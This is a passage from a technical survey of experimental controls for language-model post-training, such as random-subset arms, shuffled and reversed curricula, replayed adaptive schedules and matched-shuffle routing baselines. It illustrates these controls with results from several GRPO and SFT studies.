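Selection for a known target task has also worked better with small training sets. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding training examples similar to samples from five target tasks. With Llama 2 7B and between 500 and 10,000 examples, a gradient-based method did best on three tasks. Random subsets often caught up as the number of examples grew, and the method lost its advantage with another data pool. The study trained three models for every method but used a new subset each time only for random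 selection. The spread in the random results therefore includes variation from the choice of examples as well as from training, while the spread for the other methods includes only training variation.

Data selection can help in RL too. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) ranked problems by how strongly they engaged parts of Qwen2.5-Math-7B linked to reasoning. Training on the lowest-scoring tenth beat training on randomly selected problems by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three benchmarks. The highest-scoring tenth gained less and was indistinguishable from the middle tenth, although high engagement might be expected to mark good training data. Training on both ends and the middle of a score's range tests the explanation behind the score, as well as whether the chosen subset works.

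### Filters that run during training

An online filter scores candidate prompts during training and keeps only some of them. A run with the filter differs from plain GRPO in both data and compute, because the model learns from different prompts and the filter uses compute to score candidates or to generate rollouts that it discards.

To separate the two changes, an extra arm runs the whole filter but ignores the scores and keeps the same number of candidates at random. The filter's lead over this arm measures the value of its choices at equal compute. The arm's difference from plain GRPO at equal updates shows whether anything else about filtering helps, such as moving through the prompts faster and so repeating them less. Because the random-choice arm wastes its scoring compute, a filter can beat it and still lose to a longer run of plain GRPO, so the filter needs to be compared with both.

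Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, compared a prompt filter with both plain GRPO and a random control. At each step, the filter used the model's internal state to predict how likely the model was to solve each of 24 candidate prompts. It kept the six with predictions nearest 50%, plus two others at random. The control kept eight of the same 24 at random. With equal numbers of generated tokens and more than 50 seeds per model, the filter beat plain GRPO by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The random control did not reproduce these gains, so they depended on how the filter chose prompts.

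At equal training time, the gains fell to 1.0 and 0.5 points, and plain GRPO came within half a point of the filter when its initial learning rate was doubled. The filter's gains appeared mainly when the model was likely to fail most of the candidates. This fits the conclusion of the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) that filtering helps most when many prompts are nearly always solved or nearly always failed.

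Filtering once before training also needs a control. *DuraS2ST* (2026), on speech translation, compares GRPO on filtered prompts with GRPO on the original pool, using the same rollout budget. Rewards rose faster and reached higher levels with filtering. But the filter had already used eight rollouts per candidate, and the paper doesn't include a random subset of the same size in the comparison. If the reward curves average over the training prompts, removing unhelpful prompts could also raise the curves without improving the model.

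In RL, subsets with equal numbers of prompts can provide very different amounts of training signal. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that removing 218 prompts flagged as too hard, about a fifth of the pool, would lose only 5% of the expected useful signal, because the model never solved most of them. Removing 218 random prompts would lose 22%. Yet over five seeds, the random removal changed accuracy on one test by −0.19 points (interval −0.66 to +0.28). If losing that much signal makes no detectable difference, a filter has little room to do better than random removal.

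The same control works for individual rollouts. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) includes arms that remove 5% or 10% of rollouts at random. With groups of four, 5% is a fifth of a rollout, so the code removes one rollout from each group with probability 0.2. When a method reuses old rollouts, choosing those rollouts at random separates the benefit of reuse from that of selection. In *ExGRPO* (2025), random reuse gave a marginal gain over training without reuse, and the method's selection rules added more.

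### Shuffled and reversed order

Curriculum learning usually means training on easy examples before hard ones. To test whether the order matters, an experimenter trains on the same examples in several shuffled orders and in the reverse order, with the same number of updates. If hard-to-easy works as well as easy-to-hard, a gain over shuffling cannot come from starting with easy examples, but it might come from putting examples of similar difficulty together.

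The learning rate can complicate a comparison between data orders. Many runs reduce it towards zero, so later examples change the model less. An easy-to-hard order therefore also gives hard examples less weight than the reverse order does. Repeating the comparison with a constant learning rate would remove this difference.

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, compared five schedules, including easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and ordinary random sampling, with equal numbers of gradient updates. They used SFT and RL on six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were artificial arithmetic and logic problems, whose difficulty the team could set exactly. In one arithmetic task, the models trained on problems with one to five reasoning steps. After GRPO, their accuracy on problems with at least 11 steps was:

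| Model | Untrained (%) | Random order (%) | Easy to hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69 | 75 | 76 |

Training made a large difference for some models, but the order of the examples made almost none. On the hardest problems of another arithmetic task, three of these models scored 1 or 2 points lower with easy-to-hard order than with random order. The other schedules and SFT showed no consistent advantage either. The study compares final accuracy, so a curriculum might still speed up learning, and the results may differ on real problems, as opposed to artificial ones.

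Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, found larger but inconsistent differences. They used SFT to train three models on the same 20,000 mathematics examples in shuffled, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy order, with several measures of difficulty. These are the accuracies when difficulty is the number of reasoning steps:

| Model | Benchmark | Shuffled (%) | Easy to hard (%) | Hard to easy (%) |
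|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | GSM8K | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | MATH | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

Hard-to-easy ordering worked best for all three models on GSM8K, but on the harder MATH problems the best order depended on the model. Jia and colleagues conclude that no direction works best everywhere. Each benchmark had only 512 problems, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of problems alone, and many of the differences are too small to interpret. Llama's 8.4-point gain on GSM8K is much larger, but it is also one of the best results among many combinations of model, benchmark, difficulty measure and direction.

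The shuffled baseline may also be unrepresentative. On ASDiv, a set of simpler word problems, Mistral-7B scored 68.6% with shuffled data. Seven of the eight orders based on problem difficulty beat this by 2.9 to 5.7 points, including both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders. Sorting of any kind may have helped, but an unlucky shuffle would produce the same pattern, and the table has only one shuffled score per model and benchmark. Training on several shuffles would distinguish between these explanations.

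A scheme that selects examples during training changes both which examples the model sees and when it sees them. To separate these effects, the experimenter can record every prompt the scheme used, including repeats, and train a new model on the same list in shuffled order. The original run's lead over the shuffled run measures the effect of the order, and the shuffled run's lead over a run on a matched random subset measures the effect of the examples. If the order matters, the experimenter needs to replay the recorded schedule on a new model to test whether the order had to respond to the model's progress.

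## Static baselines and replayed schedules

A non-adaptive baseline has the same components as the adaptive scheme, but its settings do not respond to the model's progress. There are five useful ways to build one, and outperforming each supports a different claim.

| Opponent | How to build it | What a lead over it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Joint loss | Apply both training signals to every example, with one tuned weight | Separating the signals, or changing their balance, helps |
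| Tuned fixed mixture | Try several constant mixtures and keep the best | The scheme beats any constant mixture in the search |
| Average-matched mixture | Hold the proportions at the adaptive run's average | The gain needs more than the right overall proportions |
| Hand-made schedule | Write down in advance how the settings will change | The scheme beats an expert's guess |
| Replayed schedule | Copy the settings, step by step, from an adaptive run with another seed | The schedule has to react to the run it controls |

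If the adaptive scheme also chooses which examples get which recipe, its lead over any of these controls includes the gain from those choices, unless the experimenter shuffles the assignments within each step.

### A joint loss with a fixed weight

*On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* writes the joint loss for SFT and GRPO as

loss = (1 − μ) × GRPO loss + μ × SFT loss

Several common pipelines are schedules for μ. SFT followed by RL sets μ to 1 and then to 0, and methods that alternate between SFT and RL switch μ between these values. The simplest baseline for all of them is a constant μ.

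The experimenter has to tune μ, because a value of 0.5 does not give the two signals equal influence. If the SFT gradient is typically ten times as large as the GRPO gradient, SFT contributes about 91% of the combined size at μ = 0.5, and the two contribute equally near μ = 0.09. A sensible search would therefore try widely spaced values, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3.

In the scOPD experiments, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to match 8 to 15 cells to a list of cell types. A router sent rollouts with every cell right to GRPO. It sent failed rollouts to self-distillation if there was a successful rollout or a stored solution to show the teacher, and otherwise to GRPO. Averaged over five datasets, the router beat a joint loss with a fixed weight by 1.13 points on the share of cells labelled correctly and by 2.74 points on the share of problems with every cell right.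 The smallest dataset has only 63 problems, so one problem there changes the average by 0.3 points.

Yu and colleagues conclude that applying both signals to every rollout can create conflicting or unnecessary supervision. But the router also changed the balance between the signals over time. With Qwen3-8B, the share of rollouts sent to self-distillation fell from about 32% in the first epoch to 16% in the fifth. A joint loss whose self-distillation weight halves over the same period would reproduce much of that change. If the router still outperformed this baseline, the explanation about conflicting supervision would be more convincing.

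### Fixed mixtures

An equal mixture is the easiest static baseline to set up, but beating it is weak evidence that adaptation helps. Suppose that on some benchmark a constant mixture of 20% SFT and 80% RL scores 56, and an equal split scores 53. An adaptive scheme that starts at 50% SFT, gradually drops to 20% and stays there might score 55.5. It beats the equal split by 2.5 points, but only because it ended up at a better proportion. A developer who used 20% SFT from the start would have done slightly better without any adaptation.

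In pre-training, searching for fixed data proportions can itself improve a model. *DataFlex* (2026) compares two methods of setting proportions with using a dataset's natural proportions. DoReMi uses a small trial model to find one set of proportions before the main run, and ODM adjusts the proportions during the run. With Llama-3.2-3B, DoReMi raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.45 points and ODM raised it by 0.79. Without the DoReMi result, readers might attribute ODM's entire gain to adjusting the proportions during training. In a larger experiment on 30 billion tokens, DoReMi had the highest MMLU score.

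*MergeMix* (2026) tests a similar question for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. One arm kept the mixture found at the start, while the other used a mixture from a new search for the second half of the run. The paper concludes that the second search was unnecessary and that the best mixture is a stable property of the task. A single readjustment is a coarse test of stability, because the best mixture could change more than once or at another time.

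To build a tuned fixed mixture, the experimenter tries several constant proportions, with the same tuning budget as the adaptive scheme, and picks the best on validation problems. The best mixture's score is often partly due to luck, so the experimenter needs to rerun that mixture with new seeds before the final comparison.

An average-matched mixture can be computed from the log of an adaptive run, without a search. If SFT made up 60% of training in the first quarter of that run, 20% in the second and 10% in each of the others, the matched mixture has a constant 25% SFT. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero, early examples have more influence, and weighting each quarter by its average learning rate gives 35%. The experimenter could test both mixtures.

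The average of a good schedule can be a poor constant mixture. A run that spends its first half on SFT and its second half on RL averages 50% of each, but mixing them equally throughout may work badly. A static baseline matched to the scheme's average therefore doesn't replace a tuned static baseline, but it does show whether the scheme's overall proportions explain its gain.

Failing to beat an equal mixture is informative, even though beating one proves little. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, logic and science problems. It compared three adaptive mixtures with a fixed equal one, using the same 12 seeds for each. Scores are averages over 12 benchmarks, with subjects weighted equally.

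| Mixture | Score | Lead over the fixed mixture | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 49.00 | – | – |
| Favours subjects with low rewards | 49.46 | +0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 |
| Favours subjects with large advantages or few samples so far | 49.61 | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |
| Favours subjects whose rewards are changing fastest | 49.16 | +0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

All three intervals include zero, two of them only barely. With Llama-3.1-8B, all three adaptive mixtures had lower averages than the fixed one. But these controllers changed the mixture fairly little. Under the rule that favours low rewards, a subject whose average reward is 0.3 below the best subject's gets only about 1.35 times as many prompts. A stronger controller might produce a clearer result in either direction.

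The study also had a second arm with equal proportions, the ordinary GRPO baseline for its other experiments, which averaged 49.77, also over 12 seeds. It beat the supposedly equivalent fixed mixture by 0.77 points, more than any adaptive mixture did. If the runs are independent, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so it may reflect a difference in sampling or software as well as chance. Liang and colleagues compare the adaptive mixtures only with the control from the same set of runs. Experimenters can reduce such differences by running the static baseline through the adaptive scheme's code with the weights held constant.

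An adaptive method can also be useful without scoring higher than the best fixed weights. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Disagree*, train a model on video questions with separate rewards for accuracy, format and brevity, and recalculate the balance for each group of rollouts. They report accuracy competitive with thoroughly hand-tuned weights, with answers 13% to 39% shorter and no search for weights. For a claim like this, the comparison should include the compute spent finding the fixed weights.

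### Hand-made schedules

A hand-made schedule changes the settings at times the experimenter chooses in advance. Ma, Du and colleagues (2025), in *One RL to See Them All*, preferred such a schedule to an adaptive controller when they trained vision-language models to draw boxes around objects. They measured the overlap between a model's box and the correct one as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The accuracy reward equals this overlap if it reaches a threshold, and is zero otherwise.

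With the threshold at 0.5, the model learned quickly but later got worse, probably because many rough boxes received similar rewards. At 0.99, it learned slowly because few boxes received any reward. The schedule that worked best used 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 for the rest.

The adaptive controller started the threshold at 0.5. After each step, it raised the threshold by one level if the share of boxes above the threshold exceeded a target, and lowered it if the share fell short. With a target of 90%, the threshold stalled at around 0.85. With targets of 70% or less, it reached 0.99 too early and training became unstable. Ma and colleagues tried five targets and found no clear advantage over the fixed schedule, and the controller still required them to choose a target.

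This result comes from one controller, which had only eleven threshold levels and could move one level at every step, so it could go from the lowest to the highest in ten steps. A slower controller might have avoided the early jump. The team also judged these runs by accuracy at an overlap of 0.5, which is a loose measure for a schedule meant to produce very precise boxes.

A fixed schedule is more likely to fail when runs begin to learn at very different times. *DreamingGoose* (Boesch, Wee and Stranzl, 2026) converted Qwen3-1.7B into a different type of language model, which could no longer look up a value listed earlier in a text. To restore this ability, the paper used lookup exercises with an increasing distance between the list and the question. When the maximum distance grew steadily with the number of steps, three seeds reached accuracies of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.55. When it grew only while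 recent accuracy was at least 0.6, the same seeds reached 0.97, 0.98 and 0.97.

The ability appeared suddenly, and its timing varied. In closed-loop runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, it appeared after 6,500 steps with one seed and 11,000 with another, and had not appeared after 16,000 with a third. A schedule that advances at fixed steps can move a slow run on to long distances before it has learned short ones. However, Boesch and colleagues tested only one such schedule, a demanding one that reached the longest distance after 80% of training. The successful closed-loop runs at 1.7 billion parameters ended at 66% to 87% of that distance. A schedule that started later and ended at a shorter distance might have worked more often.

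The schedule can also come from a prediction instead of an expert's guess. *RegMix-D* (2026), on pre-training data, fits a model to the losses from small trial runs. That model can produce a complete schedule before the main run, or adjust the mixture during the run based on the losses so far. Comparing the two is a good test of whether observing the run helps, because both use the same predictor.

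### Replaying another run's schedule

If an adaptive scheme beats a hand-made schedule, it may have reacted usefully to the model, or it may just have found a schedule that would suit any run. Replaying its schedule in another run can separate these explanations. Psychologists use a similar design, called yoking, in which two subjects receive the same events but only one controls them. In an experiment by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, one dog could end its electric shocks by pressing a panel. A second dog received shocks of the same number and length, but pressing its panel had no effect. Most of the yoked dogs later failed to learn to escape, which differences in the amount of shock could not explain.

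*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapted this design to pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B. In each pair, both copies played a game in which they answered A or B twice. One copy was likely to earn a reward if it gave a particular sequence of answers. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Schulz then kept only the copies' weights and trained both on a new task. The copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster in all eight pairs, with an average advantage of 4.0 points of expected reward.

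The design equalized the rewards but not the answers. The copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies gave it in 634. To measure the effect of practicing the sequence, Schulz trained other copies on the same answers without the rewards. They gained 3.35 points over reference copies that had learned from no rewards, compared with 3.81 for copies with control, so practice could explain much of the benefit. In a second experiment, both copies had identical answers and equal numbers of rewards, but the copy whose rewards depended on the answers still learned the next task faster.

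An adaptive post-training run determines the settings at each step, such as the share of prompts from each difficulty level. A replayed run uses the same settings at each step, regardless of its own progress, but draws its own examples and generates its own rollouts.

Schulz also discusses the psychologist Russell Church's 1964 objection to yoking, which is that events fit the behaviour of the animal that controls them better than its partner's, and testing more pairs does not remove this bias. With a training schedule, that better fit is what the experimenter wants to measure, because reacting to a run is useful only if the resulting schedule suits that run better than it suits others.

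The replay must use a different seed from the adaptive run. If both use seed 42, the starting model, examples, random draws and settings are all the same, so every update and the final model are the same too. The two scores will then match, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware, even if adaptation was essential. A short replay on the same seed is still a good way to check that the log is complete.

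With several adaptive runs, the experimenter can pass each schedule on to the next seed. For seeds 42, 43, 44 and 1, the replay arm would look like this:

| Seed of the replayed run | Source of its schedule |
|---|---|
| 42 | Adaptive run with seed 1 |
| 43 | Adaptive run with seed 42 |
| 44 | Adaptive run with seed 43 |
| 1 | Adaptive run with seed 44 |

Each seed and each schedule appears once in the adaptive arm and once in the replay arm, so neither arm benefits more from a favourable seed or a generally good schedule. The average difference between the arms estimates how much better a schedule works in the run that produced it than in another run. If the difference is close to zero, a developer can record one adaptive run and reuse its schedule without further monitoring. In the lookup exercises, a replay would probably fail whenever a slow learner received a fast learner's schedule.

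### The closed-loop curriculum on Countdown

The October 2026 study by Pant and colleagues compares plain GRPO, a fixed schedule and a closed-loop version of that schedule on Countdown problems. Each problem gives the model two to five numbers and a target, and the model has to write an arithmetic expression that uses every number once and equals the target. Problems with more numbers are harder, which gives four difficulty levels, numbered here from 0 to 3.

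At step *t* of *T*, both curricula centre their sampling on level

*x* = 3 × (*t* ÷ (*T* − 1))ᵝ

Probabilities are highest for levels near *x* and follow a bell curve of width σ, but every level keeps a small minimum weight. A lower β moves the run to hard problems sooner. Halfway through training, *x* is 2.12 when β is 0.50 and 2.35 when β is 0.35.

The fixed schedule keeps both β and σ at 0.50. The closed-loop controller tests the model every 100 steps on 100 separate problems from each level and compares its accuracy with that level's upper and lower thresholds (30% and 10% for problems with three numbers). The controller lowers β and speeds up the curriculum when accuracy is above the upper thresholds, and raises β when accuracy is below the lower ones. If the model gets worse on the two easiest levels, the controller raises σ to spread practice over more levels. It keeps β between 0.35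 and 0.70 and σ between 0.40 and 0.80, and moves both back towards 0.50 when it detects nothing to correct.

The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 1,600 steps, with the same rollout budget in all three arms. The controller's tests came on top of that budget and added about 6,000 answers per run. In the one set of runs that the team timed, the closed-loop run took about an hour and a half longer than the fixed schedule. These are the accuracies:

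| Seed | GRPO (%) | Fixed schedule (%) | Closed loop (%) | Closed loop minus fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43.2 | 44.5 | 45.8 | +1.3 |
| 43 | 47.0 | 41.9 | 58.9 | +17.0 |
| 44 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 25.1 | +5.9 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 34.3 | 39.9 | +5.6 |
| Mean | 26.4 | 35.0 | 42.4 | +7.45 |

The closed loop beats GRPO by 16.0 points on average, but the fixed schedule alone accounts for 8.6 of those points. Both gains over GRPO depend heavily on seeds 44 and 1, where plain GRPO collapsed.

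The comparison with the fixed schedule is the better test of adaptation. The four paired differences have a standard deviation of about 6.70 points, so the standard error of their mean is 6.70 ÷ √4, or about 3.35 points. With only four seeds, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about −3.2 to +18.1 points. The closed loop outperformed the fixed schedule on every seed, but the data are also compatible with no average benefit. Pant and colleagues therefore do not claim statistical significance.

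They calibrated the controller on seed 42 and then included that seed in the results. Reusing a calibration seed usually favours the new method, but here the controller's lead is smallest on that seed. Without it, the mean difference rises to 9.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.75. A bigger problem is that they calibrated only the controller and left the fixed schedule at its preset values. On three of the four seeds, the controller lowered β to between about 0.35 and 0.40. A fixed schedule with β at 0.37 might have produced much of the same benefit without any tests during training.

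The controller behaved differently on seed 44. The model made little progress on problems with three numbers, so β stayed near 0.50, and σ rose to about 0.63 as accuracy on easier problems fell. This shows that the controller responded to the run, but not that its response helped. The experiment lacks a replayed-schedule arm, which would take four more runs, arranged as in the table of seeds above. The run with seed 44 would follow the fast schedule from seed 43, which is a good test of whether a slow learner needs its own schedule.

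A further experiment on seed 43 suggests that these runs are very sensitive to small changes. When the team kept σ at 0.50 and let only β adapt, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 26.2%, even though σ had stayed close to 0.50 in the original run and the completely fixed schedule had scored 41.9%. If such a small change can lower accuracy by 32.7 points, much of the closed loop's 17-point lead over the fixed schedule may be due to chance.

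The study therefore shows only that the closed-loop curriculum beat one particular fixed schedule on these four seeds, with one model and one task. It does not establish whether the gain required the schedule to react to each run.

### Learned timing on frozen weights

*A Score Is Not a Policy* (Chadha, September 2026) shows how to test a controller without training a new model for each baseline. The controller in the study decides when a small reasoning model replaces its plan. After training, Chadha froze the weights and forced the replacement to happen after the same pass on every problem. The learned and forced timings used the same weights and test problems, so variation between training runs could not affect the comparison.

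Chadha also matched the number of plans. Using separate problems, Chadha adjusted the controller's threshold until the model used about two plans per problem, without considering accuracy. These are the results for the three training runs:

| Seed | Learned timing (%) | Best forced timing (%) | What the controller usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.70 | 48.75 | Replaced the plan after pass 2 on 99.2% of problems |
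| 1 | 48.61 | 48.95 | Varied its timing widely |
| 2 | 47.49 | 47.55 | Kept the first plan throughout on 78.6% of problems |

Learned timing never beat the best forced timing, even though the model had trained with the learned controller in place. The comparison favors forced timing, because the best one was selected by its test score, which a developer could not do. The result for seed 0 doesn't depend on this advantage, because a random choice among the six possible timings would also have beaten the one the controller almost always used.

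For seed 0, a controller that knew every outcome in advance would have beaten the best fixed timing by only 0.14 points. It would have improved the answers to 281 of 3,686 problems, and eight of those problems accounted for half the gain. Measuring this margin first can show whether a controller is worth building.

Chadha trained a tiny model, with internal vectors of 32 numbers, on an ordinary processor for 400 steps. It never got a complete answer right, so the percentages refer to individual tokens. The results are little evidence of how well adaptive control would work in a large language model. The frozen-weight test also has no direct equivalent for a post-training schedule, because the schedule changes the weights, so each alternative schedule needs its own training run.

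## Random routing

Random routing tests whether a router gives each recipe to the right examples. It compares the router with an arm that uses the same recipes but assigns them at random. A replayed schedule tests only whether a run has to set its own proportions. Random routing has several versions, and a router can beat the weaker ones without matching recipes to examples well.

### Five versions, from weakest to strongest

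| Version | How it assigns recipes | What a router's lead over it can include |
|---|---|---|
| One recipe per round | Draws one recipe and applies it to every example in the round | Mixing within a batch, proportions, schedule, assignment |
| Uniform per example | Gives each example an equal chance of every recipe | Proportions, schedule, assignment |
| Fixed proportions | Assigns examples at random in the router's average proportions | Schedule, assignment |
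| Matched shuffle | Keeps the router's counts at every step and permutes them among the examples | Assignment on any signal |
| Equal-accuracy shuffle | Permutes only among examples with the same number of correct rollouts | Assignment on signals other than accuracy |

Drawing one recipe per round is a weak control partly because it depends so much on luck. With four equally likely recipes and ten rounds, about 22% of runs will omit at least one recipe.

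Fixed proportions remove that problem but do not reproduce how the router's proportions change over time. The router in *scOPD*, for example, roughly halved its use of self-distillation during training, so a random arm fixed at the router's average would use less self-distillation than the router early on and more later.

How closely a random control matches the method being tested can considerably change the measured gain. In *Distillation as Probability Transport*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied distillation from a stronger teacher. When training makes one token less likely, their method moves the lost probability to tokens that the teacher rates more highly than the student does. They compared this with two random choices of destination, keeping the size of the updates and the tokens that lose probability the same. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 62.72% with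 unmatched random destinations, 63.72% with random destinations of similar rank and frequency, and 64.43% with the teacher's. The teacher's choice seems to add 1.71 points when compared with the unmatched control, but adds 0.71 when compared with the matched one. The unmatched control also scored below ordinary distillation (63.34%), which does not direct the lost probability to chosen tokens.

### Reversed routing and one-signal rules

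Reversed routing is a further, non-random arm that gives each example the recipe the router rates least suitable. Swapping two recipes also swaps their shares of the examples, which was the problem with the reversal in *H²SD*. To keep the shares fixed, the experimenter can rank the examples by router score and fill the same quotas from the opposite end of the ranking. If reversed routing performs as well as the original routing, the router's signal probably has little to do with which recipe helps.

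A one-signal rule uses a single threshold. *I-SDPO* (2026) sends a question to self-distillation only if all its rollouts fail and a reference answer is available. All other questions go to GRPO. A more complicated router should beat a rule like this at equal recipe counts, a comparison that the accuracy-only arm in *From Rollouts to Recipes* allows. *GIST* (2026), which selects tokens to train on within recorded answers, includes both a random control and a one-signal control. The first keeps as many random tokens in each correct answer as the method would select, and the second keeps the same number of tokens with the highest probability.

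### The matched shuffle step by step

```
for each training step:
    batch    = next examples from the data loader
    rollouts = several answers per example from the current model
    rewards  = check(rollouts)
    advantages = GRPO advantages from all rollouts of each example
    chosen   = router(batch, rollouts, rewards)

    assigned = copy of chosen
    for each set S of examples that can receive the same recipes:
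        assigned[S] = random permutation of chosen[S]

    check that each recipe has the same count in chosen and assigned
    log chosen, assigned and the tokens used by each recipe
    update the model on batch, using assigned
```

For the equal-accuracy shuffle, the examples in each set must also have the same number of correct rollouts. The permutation needs its own random number generator, because drawing from the generator that samples rollouts would change the rollouts. The permutation should also be new at every step.

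The choice of which questions to permute among matters when a recipe has requirements, as SDPO does when there is no written feedback. Permuting the router's assignments only among eligible questions meets these requirements, but the router's lead over random routing then excludes any benefit from the eligibility rule.

For a router that assigns individual rollouts, the experimenter also has to decide whether to permute the assignments across the whole batch or only within each question. Permuting across the batch changes how many of a question's rollouts get each recipe, while permuting within each question keeps those numbers and tests only which of its rollouts get which recipe. In both cases, the code should calculate the advantages before the permutation, from all of a question's rollouts, as *H²SD* does. Otherwise, moving a rollout to self-distillation would change the advantages of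 the question's remaining rollouts.

The same idea works for schemes that adapt a weight or a reward. *Search-G1* (2026), on training models to search selectively, shuffles one of its per-question signals among the questions. With Qwen2.5-3B, the full method scored 0.368 on the first of three reported measures, compared with 0.341 with the signal shuffled and 0.339 with both that signal and a related one removed. The signal was useful only when its values were matched to the right questions.

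### What the matched shuffle removes

Let *g*ₖ(*x*) be the benefit of giving recipe *k* to example *x*, and let *p*ₖ(*x*) be the probability that an arm does so. The average benefit per example is

value = E[Σₖ *p*ₖ(*x*) *g*ₖ(*x*)] = Σₖ (E[*p*ₖ] E[*g*ₖ] + Cov(*p*ₖ, *g*ₖ))

E is the average over examples, and the second step follows from the definition of covariance. The product E[*p*ₖ] E[*g*ₖ] depends only on how often the arm uses a recipe and how much the recipe helps on average. The covariance is positive if the arm gives the recipe more often to the examples that benefit more from it.

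In the matched shuffle, every example in the batch has the same chance of getting each recipe. The averages E[*p*ₖ] stay the same, but *p*ₖ no longer varies between examples, so the covariances are zero. Subtracting one arm from the other leaves

router − matched shuffle = Σₖ Cov(*p*ₖ, *g*ₖ)

Suppose the examples form two equal groups. Recipe A gives a benefit of 4 on the first group and 0 on the second, while recipe B gives 1 and 3.

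| Arm | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for every example | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B for every example | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Random, half each | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Correct routing | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Reversed routing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With correct routing, the covariance is 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, and their sum is the 1.5-point lead over random routing. Reversed routing makes both covariances negative and scores 1.5 points below random routing. A paper that compared its router only with the reversed version would report a lead of 3.0 points, twice the lead over random routing.

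With two recipes, the sum simplifies to the covariance between the assignment and the difference in benefit between the recipes, a formula given in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*. An example that benefits equally from both recipes therefore adds nothing to the value of routing, even if it helps the model a lot.

The paper also derives an upper limit on a router's lead over the shuffle. If the router sends a share *p* of the examples to one recipe, its lead can't exceed √(*p*(1 − *p*)) times the standard deviation of the difference in benefit. In the example above, that standard deviation is 3, so the limit is 1.5 when *p* is 50% but about 0.65 when *p* is 5%. A router that rarely uses one of its recipes can therefore beat the shuffle by only a small margin. At 5%, the shuffle also leaves about 90% of examples with the recipe the router chose (0.05² + 0.95²). A small lead may be the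 best any router could achieve at those proportions, so it would be unfair to compare it with the lead of a router that splits examples evenly.

The equal-accuracy shuffle splits the covariance in two. If *a* is the number of correct rollouts,

Cov(*p*ₖ, *g*ₖ) = Cov(E[*p*ₖ | *a*], E[*g*ₖ | *a*]) + E[Cov(*p*ₖ, *g*ₖ | *a*)]

The first term is the value of choosing recipes by accuracy, and the second is the value of distinguishing between examples with the same accuracy. The matched shuffle removes both, while the equal-accuracy shuffle removes only the second. If a router uses accuracy alone, it gives all examples with the same accuracy the same recipe, so the equal-accuracy shuffle doesn't change any assignments.

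### What changes after the first update

The derivation treats training as one step to which each example contributes separately. This is a reasonable approximation for a single small update, because the gradient for a batch is an average over its examples and the change in the test score is therefore close to a sum of separate effects. It is still not exact, since common optimizers rescale the combined gradient.

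In a full run, each recipe's benefit changes as the model learns and depends on the other's. If self-distillation teaches the model to solve a question it used to fail every time, GRPO can start learning from that question, so the later improvement cannot be credited to either recipe alone.

The router's counts also drift. After the first update, the routed and shuffled arms have different models, so the router assigns their rollouts differently. Suppose both arms start by sending 40% of rollouts to self-distillation. If good assignments help the model improve faster, the share might fall to 15% in the routed arm by mid-run but only to 25% in the shuffled one. The shuffle still matches the router's counts within its own run, but no longer matches those in the routed run. The final difference between the arms then includes the effects of different proportions and different amounts of compute,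 because the router runs the teacher only on rollouts it sends to self-distillation.

Plotting the recipe counts for both arms shows how far the counts have diverged. If the gap is large, the experimenter can add an arm that replays the routed run's counts but assigns examples at random. If the two random arms score about the same, the divergence probably had little effect on the scores.

Another option is to briefly train two copies of a checkpoint from the routed run, one with the router and one with the shuffle. Repeating this at several checkpoints measures the value of assignment under conditions close to those of the derivation. However, the differences will be small compared with the noise, and short runs miss benefits that take longer to appear.

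### Why beating random routing is not enough

When a recipe harms some examples, random routing can do worse than the best single recipe. Suppose there are two equally sized groups of examples. Recipe A gives a benefit of 3 on both, while recipe B gives 4 on the first and −2 on the second. Using A for everything yields an average benefit of 3.0, and randomly routing half of each group to each recipe yields 2.0. A router that picks the better recipe for 70% of the examples in each group yields 2.6. This is 0.6 points better than randomly shuffling its assignments, but worse than using A for everything. To beat A alone, the router would have to pick the better recipe for more than five-sixths of the examples in each group.

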